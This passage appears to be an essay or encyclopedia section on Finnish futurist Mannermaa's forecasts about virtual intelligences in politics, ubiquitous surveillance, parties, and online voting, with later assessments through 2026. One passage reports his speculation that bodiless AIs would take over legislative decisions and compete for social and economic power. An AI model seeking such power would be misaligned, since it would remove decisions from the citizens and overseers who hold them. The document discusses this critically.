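Mannermaa argued that if decision-making moved entirely into networks and was left to artificial intelligence, putting that intelligence into clumsy robots would be a pointless step backwards. Human beings, whom he called even clumsier, would only slow a virtual superintelligence down. He used "virtual intelligence" to mean an artificial intelligence that acts in networks without a body. He also cited the American writer Gregory Stock, who thought that people and technology were growing together into one global superorganism, "Metaman".

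Mannermaa therefore rejects the robots because they are too old-fashioned. Doughty, who teaches political economy in Toronto, read the passage differently. He praised Mannermaa for staying "on the safe side of sanity" and quoted the sentence that rejects the robot parliament, up to the words about immaterial industry. It reminded him of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued in 1967 that computers must have bodies to be intelligent.

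The comparison doesn't work. If Dreyfus is right, the bodiless superintelligence that Mannermaa offers as an alternative to robots cannot exist. Mannermaa's argument, by contrast, implies that bodies add only delay to political decision-making. Doughty stops quoting just before the argument turns this way. The passage leads towards a more radical possibility, a legislature with neither people nor robots, but he read it as a limit on speculation. His general impression of a cautious author fits other parts of the work better, such as the refusal of the transhumanist label and the modest claims for expert systems.

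The argument is also weaker than its confident tone suggests. It shows at most that if machines took over political decisions, they would not need to sit in a chamber, and it gives no reason to think they will take over. Mannermaa also qualified the premise in an endnote to the information society chapter, where he wrote that nobody should play down face-to-face contact, that politicians need confidential talks, and that Parliament is, for now, a social community. He expected people to find virtual substitutes for all this. Still, if a parliament reaches decisions partly through trust between negotiators, the flow of information does not fully describe its work.

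Mannermaa's virtual intelligences have no bodies, but they still negotiate with one another and take positions on the wording of laws, so he did not assume that a superior intelligence would simply calculate the right answer. He thought it "pretty much certain" that within a hundred years different virtual intelligences and their developers would compete for social and economic power. This claim is much stronger than anything in thesis 17, and he did not explain how a society would move from systems that check decisions to systems that make them.

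He ended by asking where these intelligences would get their ideologies, whom or what they would represent, and what values they would hold. He wrote that the question was not about the technology itself, at least not in the beginning. His discussion of technocracy a few pages earlier gives part of an answer. Advanced technology such as nuclear power, he argued there, carries the values of its designers and producers, and of the economic and social system that makes it possible. A hammer is different, because it can build a house or hurt someone, and it would be unreasonable to blame its inventor. By the same reasoning, a virtual intelligence would start out with the values of the people who built it and paid for it, and citizens who had no say in building or funding it would have no particular reason to accept its laws.

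Under Dator's definition, a parliament of virtual intelligences could be democratic only if the people affected could influence it constantly, but Mannermaa had left people out because they were too slow to keep up. He proposed trials of continuous voting, in which citizens could withdraw their vote from a human member of parliament at any time. He did not say how they would withdraw it from a virtual intelligence.

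## The book on surveillance and the later record of the forecasts, 2008 to 2026

In 2008 Mannermaa published *Jokuveli – Elämä ja vaikuttaminen ubiikkiyhteiskunnassa* ("Some Brother: Life and influence in the ubiquitous society"), a book about an idea that fills only a few pages of the report to Parliament. A ubiquitous society is one whose everyday surroundings contain networked computers. The title plays on Big Brother, the single watcher in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

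### Many watchers and no plan

Mannermaa had introduced the idea in 2007 with ordinary examples. A mobile phone reveals where its owner is. A grocery shop records what its customers buy, and he expected its data to soon describe their habits better than they could themselves. A health centre checks remotely whether an elderly woman has woken up and taken her tablets, and stores her records for decades. He expected genetic data to add a new and very personal kind of information.

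Most people would approve of each of these services, and Mannermaa stressed that most monitoring happens with the best of intentions. The shop wants to sell and the health centre wants to know that its patient is alive, but their records can add up to a surveillance society even if nobody wants one. Mannermaa compared this to Adam Smith's "invisible hand", by which people pursuing their own interests produce a market that none of them designed. He wrote that Big Brother has one address, while Some Brother has many, and people cannot see all of them. Ordinary citizens are also among the watchers.

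The comparison explains why people have nobody in charge to complain to, but it works less well as reassurance. A buyer who dislikes a price can refuse the purchase, but a person who dislikes the total amount of monitoring cannot avoid it by refusing one service, because each service contributes only a little.

Mannermaa separated three effects of surveillance: monitoring, knowing and eternal memory. Monitoring changes behaviour, as when drivers slow down because they are certain to be caught speeding. Knowing lets a company or authority build a profile from scattered facts. He seemed most troubled by eternal memory. People forgive partly because they forget, and someone who had made a mess of life could once move to another town and start again, but permanent records take that away. He granted that villagers in agrarian society had also lived under their neighbours' eyes, but the new observer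 would be "a faceless society". He compared this to life in an aquarium, and he expected the people in power to live in one as well.

Mannermaa proposed few definite rules in the 2007 report. Finnish law already required authorities to destroy personal data they no longer needed, and he asked which data they would destroy and whether they would actually do it. He wanted legislators to guarantee competition so that economic power would not collect in a few hands. He also recommended that citizens and politicians repeatedly decide who may monitor, know and remember, since new technology would keep making earlier decisions obsolete. He suggested public "futures panels" of citizens, experts and decision-makers as one place to do this. This approach is realistic about technology, but it gives little help to a person who wants a record deleted now.

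Jyrki Kasvi, a member of Parliament who had sat on the steering group for Mannermaa's report, wrote about the same problem in "Code is stronger than law", a chapter in the Parliament of Finland's 2008 collection on the ubiquitous society. One section is headed "Who watches the watchers?"

### A disappointed reviewer

The media researcher Janne Matikainen had long been interested in surveillance and was delighted that the book had appeared. In *Jokuveli valvoo*, a review for the journal *Tiedotustutkimus*, Matikainen (2008) praised the inventive title and the definition of a ubiquitous society as one in which anyone can connect wirelessly anywhere, at any time and through any device. He also liked the observations on how online and offline life merge, though he doubted that it still made sense to separate the "virtual" from the rest.

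The reviewer complained mostly about a lack of depth. He wrote that the book is rich but scattered and presents hardly any research results. Mannermaa used *Star Wreck*, a science fiction parody that Finnish amateurs made and gave away online, as evidence that the film industry had changed, but one film is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The reviewer tired of labels such as "John Wayne" for roaming professionals and "Woody Allen" for a society that never closes. He also found it odd that a book in a business series should criticise the pursuit of growth and profit.

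Matikainen mainly objected that the book does not examine the nature of surveillance in much depth. The chapter on power deals mostly with representative democracy and its links to the economy and ideologies. Matikainen's own account starts from the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is looking. On this view, the possibility of being watched is enough to create a society of surveillance, whether or not anyone reads the data. He also noted how often Mannermaa repeated that Some Brother need not be a bad thing, and took this as a sign that anyone who wrote about technology's dubious consequences at the time had to defend himself first.

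The objection is good, because the panopticon explains why people may behave differently before anyone has used a record against them. But Bentham's prison has one watchtower, and Mannermaa argued that the new arrangement has no centre. A full account would need both ideas. Matikainen was mildly disappointed and recommended the book to newcomers, but not as a set text for students.

Later Finnish writers kept Mannermaa's image of the aquarium more faithfully than his distinction between it and Big Brother. Kaivo-oja (2014), in *Ubiikkiteknologia ja media-alan tulevaisuus*, a study from the Finland Futures Research Centre, cites Mannermaa for the aquarium directly after warning about an Orwellian Big Brother society, as though the two were the same. Kotiranta (2016), in *Kaikkialla läsnäoleva*, a master's thesis at the University of Lapland, cites the book for the claim that ubiquitous technology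 gathers information automatically and passively, and that the information does not disappear.

Kotiranta adds that collecting data has become cheap, but turning it into useful knowledge still takes large resources. The wealthiest organisations therefore control the bottlenecks, and their power helps them gain more, which weakens the picture of many equal watchers. Mannermaa had mentioned the danger of concentrated economic power in a sentence or two, but Kotiranta treats it as the normal result.

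### Privacy after 2008

Mannermaa correctly forecast that the limits of supervision and the protection of privacy would become "permanent fixtures on the political agenda" by 2017. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency collected. The following year the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that people could ask search engines to remove certain results about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, includes a right to have personal data erased, a partial legal answer to the complaint that society never forgets.

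The Snowden affair also shows how easily surveillance by many parties can become surveillance by one. Companies had gathered much of the data for their own reasons, and a state then obtained it. Mannermaa had an early example from 2006, when the US Department of Justice demanded search records from Google. Google went to court to resist, while Microsoft and Yahoo had handed over some of theirs. He allowed that monitoring would become "less gentle" if one player acquired supreme power, but a government can obtain the data without supreme power if it can legally demand copies.

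In 2020 a criminal who had stolen patient records from the Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo tried to blackmail the patients. Mannermaa had set criminal misuse aside as a separate issue, but it is hard to separate from well-meant data collection, because thieves steal the records that organisations store.

### The parties

Mannermaa forecast that the party system in 2017 would be much like the one he knew. Older voters saw voting as a duty, and he thought their growing numbers would keep that system in place.

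He was right if the map means the list of parties. The same eight won the mainland's seats in 2007 and in 2015, the last parliamentary election before his deadline. But their sizes changed. The Finns Party, a populist party that wants much less immigration, won 5 of the 200 seats in 2007, 39 in 2011 and 38 in 2015, when it joined the government.

Mannermaa dismissed parties "running on a mandate of xenophobia" as weak and very short-lived. The remark comes from his theses for the period after 2017, so it should be judged from then on. In June 2017 the Finns Party elected as leader Jussi Halla-aho, best known for opposing immigration. About half of its members of Parliament, including all its ministers, left to form a more moderate party, which lost all its seats in 2019. The Finns Party itself won 39 seats that year and 46 in 2023, when it returned to government. The *Finland* page of the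 polling site Pollitic.EU still lists it in the governing coalition, with 45 seats.

Its support was not fading in late 2026 either. Demokraatti's *Ylen gallup* (2026) reports a November poll for the broadcaster Yle that put the party second with 16.7 per cent, behind the Social Democrats with 22.9 and ahead of the prime minister's National Coalition with 15.4. Kaleva's *HS-gallup* (2026) reports that a poll for the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* two weeks later put it just behind the National Coalition.

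Mannermaa's forecast was wrong. When the Finns Party split, the wing that cared most about immigration survived. In his defence, the party's support never depended only on immigration. It descends from an older rural protest party, and in 2011 it gained a lot from anger at the rescue of indebted euro countries.

The mistake probably came from his theory that small tribes were replacing the classes on which big parties had relied. He expected being Finnish to become one identity among several. He wrote in the same report that racism and other ideologies of hatred would probably thrive, but he did not foresee that nationality could hold a large party together, as class once had.

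His longer forecast, that the old parties would slowly wither, looks better so far. The Social Democrats, the National Coalition and the Centre Party took about two thirds of the vote in 2007 and had a combined 50.5 per cent in Yle's poll. But the voters did not leave for the virtual parties he had imagined. Demokraatti cites the pollster Tuomo Turja as saying that the National Coalition had lost supporters mainly to the Finns Party, and that the Left Alliance had gained them mainly from the Social Democrats.

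### Voting by computer

Mannermaa was most confident about voting technology. Three municipalities, Karkkila, Kauniainen and Vihti, were to try electronic voting at polling stations in 2008. He forecast that it would then spread very quickly and that Finns would have tried online voting in several elections by 2017. He also proposed offering online voting in all major elections by that year and complained that Finland had been "stalling".

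His model was Estonia, which had held the first local elections with full online voting in 2005. Jatta Jännäri described the system in the report. Voters put an identity card into a reader, chose a candidate and confirmed the choice with a secret code. Anyone who had voted under pressure could vote again online, or on paper on election day, and only the last online vote or the paper vote counted. About 9,300 people, 1 per cent of voters, used the system, and 30 of them voted again on paper. An Estonian expert predicted 30,000 online voters for the 2007 parliamentary election, which was almost exactly right. By 2023 more than half of Estonian voters were voting online.

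The Finnish trial failed because some voters took their card out of the machine before they had finished confirming their choice, not because of hacking. The system did not record 232 votes. In 2009 the Supreme Administrative Court ordered the three municipalities to hold new elections, and in 2010 the government stopped developing the system. It later looked into online voting, but in December 2017, the month of the centenary, a Ministry of Justice working group concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits.

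Mannermaa wrote that online voting would "not pose any problems" in the future, though on the same page he listed secrecy, free choice and verifiable results as crucial issues. Secrecy and free choice are hard to combine with verifiable results, because a system that proves to voters how their ballots were counted can also help someone else check how they voted. Estonia accepted some risk and Finland did not, so the outcome depended more on political judgment than on technical skill. Mannermaa's own theory that politics changes more slowly than technology should have made him more careful with this forecast.

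He also hoped that online voting would reverse the fall in turnout. Voters continued to use paper ballots, but turnout among those living in Finland still rose from about 68 per cent in 2007 to about 72 per cent in 2019. He expected cardboard election posters to vanish from the streets before 2017, but they remained in use.

### Referendums, swarms and services

Mannermaa forecast that referendums would remain rare until 2017, because of the ceremony around them and because good opinion polls might make advisory votes unnecessary. Finland held no national referendum in those years; the last had been the 1994 vote on joining the European Union. He also expected referendums "within tribes", in which only nurses or only pedestrians might vote, to be routine from 2017, but they have not become part of Finnish politics.

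One of Mannermaa's proposals did better than either forecast. He wanted citizens to be able to put a matter before Parliament by collecting names online, perhaps about 40,000 of them. Finland introduced such a citizens' initiative in 2012, with a threshold of 50,000 names, and in 2014 Parliament approved equal marriage on the basis of one. Finns did use the reform he had proposed, but this does not show that the report influenced the law, since other people were asking for the same thing.

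Mannermaa used the term "swarm activism", borrowed from the consultancy Alternative Futures Associates, for campaigns that spread through online networks without any organisation in charge. He expected people to start movements online within days or hours. The forecast partly described what was already happening, since his examples included the 1999 protests at the World Trade Organization's meeting in Seattle and an e-mail exchange between a student and Nike that spread awareness of conditions in factories making its shoes. Later movements still fit the forecast well. The #MeToo movement against sexual harassment spread around the world within days in October 2017, and a year later French drivers organised the "yellow vest" protests largely through Facebook.

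Mannermaa saw participation as a strong new force within and between societies, but in 2020 Koskiaho found it difficult to see any such growth outside social media. People who wanted to damage democracy also used the networks. Koskiaho noted that methods for disrupting elections online had developed, but no general model of virtual democracy.

Mannermaa's forecast for public services was close. He wrote that by 2017 people would be able to handle almost all their important business with the authorities online, and that service points would survive as far as money allowed. By then Finns could deal with their taxes, apply for social benefits and read their own prescriptions and health records on the internet. Mannermaa had also warned of a "digital democracy divide" and called for broadband in every household. Koskiaho argues that nobody has built a working form of democracy to defend old people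 who must manage their affairs in a fast-changing digital world.

Perhaps his clearest success was the prediction that in less than ten years shops would be free to open on Sundays, with a few exceptions. Finland abolished its restrictions on shop opening hours at the start of 2016.

### Koskiaho's assessment

Mannermaa died in 2012 and saw only the first of these results. Koskiaho, a professor emerita of social policy at the University of Tampere, reviewed the whole report in early 2020 and judged that most of its landmarks were still in use, though some signals had grown weaker and others stronger. The problems of 2020 were already visible in 2006, but it was not clear how large each would be relative to the others.

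She thought Mannermaa had been too optimistic about how democracy would develop in the information society. Young people had lost interest in representative democracy, as he expected, but virtual democracy had not replaced it on any large scale. He had hoped for a peaceful multicultural society but was not sure it would come about, and multiculturalism had since become the subject of a bitter political conflict linked to the far right.

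He had also been a little too restrained about markets. He treated market liberalism and the Nordic welfare society as alternatives, in separate scenarios, but Koskiaho argued that the two had grown together as private companies moved into services that public authorities used to run. She thought the European Union was helping to drive this in Europe and that the report gave too little weight to Finland's dependence on the EU.

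This criticism applies to the scenario method as much as to Mannermaa. A set of separate scenarios encourages readers to ask which one will happen, when the future may combine parts of several. Mannermaa knew this, and said in 1998 that the real future is always one outside the set. Koskiaho suggested tying futures research more closely to social theory, which might help researchers judge which trends will combine. But the party forecast went wrong because of a theory, so this would not necessarily have improved it.

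Her reading is less convincing where she connects the report with Francis Fukuyama's idea that liberal democracy had defeated rival ideologies. Mannermaa wrote that it would be naive to expect a "triumphal march for democracy", and his first thesis for the years after 2017 is that other models will challenge democracy. He was much more optimistic about what technology would do for democracies than about their winning everywhere.

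Koskiaho's own postscript shows how hard such judgments are. In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic reached Finland, she noted that support had shifted within weeks from the far right to the Social Democrats, and that earlier crises had strengthened Finns' attachment to basic values. Three years later, the Finns Party had its best election result ever.

### Whose values?

Mannermaa attached no date to his question about whose values virtual intelligences would hold. Developers now publish partial answers. In January 2026 the American company Anthropic released what it calls a constitution, a document it uses in training that describes the values it wants its AI model Claude to have. The company asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, to treat political questions even-handedly, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.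 An AI with these values would be rather different from the rival partisans of Mannermaa's robot parliament. But the document fits his remark that advanced technology carries the values of its makers, since a company wrote it and no electorate voted on it. Such a document also records only what a developer intends, and the model may behave differently. Mannermaa raised a good question about political representation, but he gave it two sentences and did not discuss how anyone might instil values in a machine or check them.
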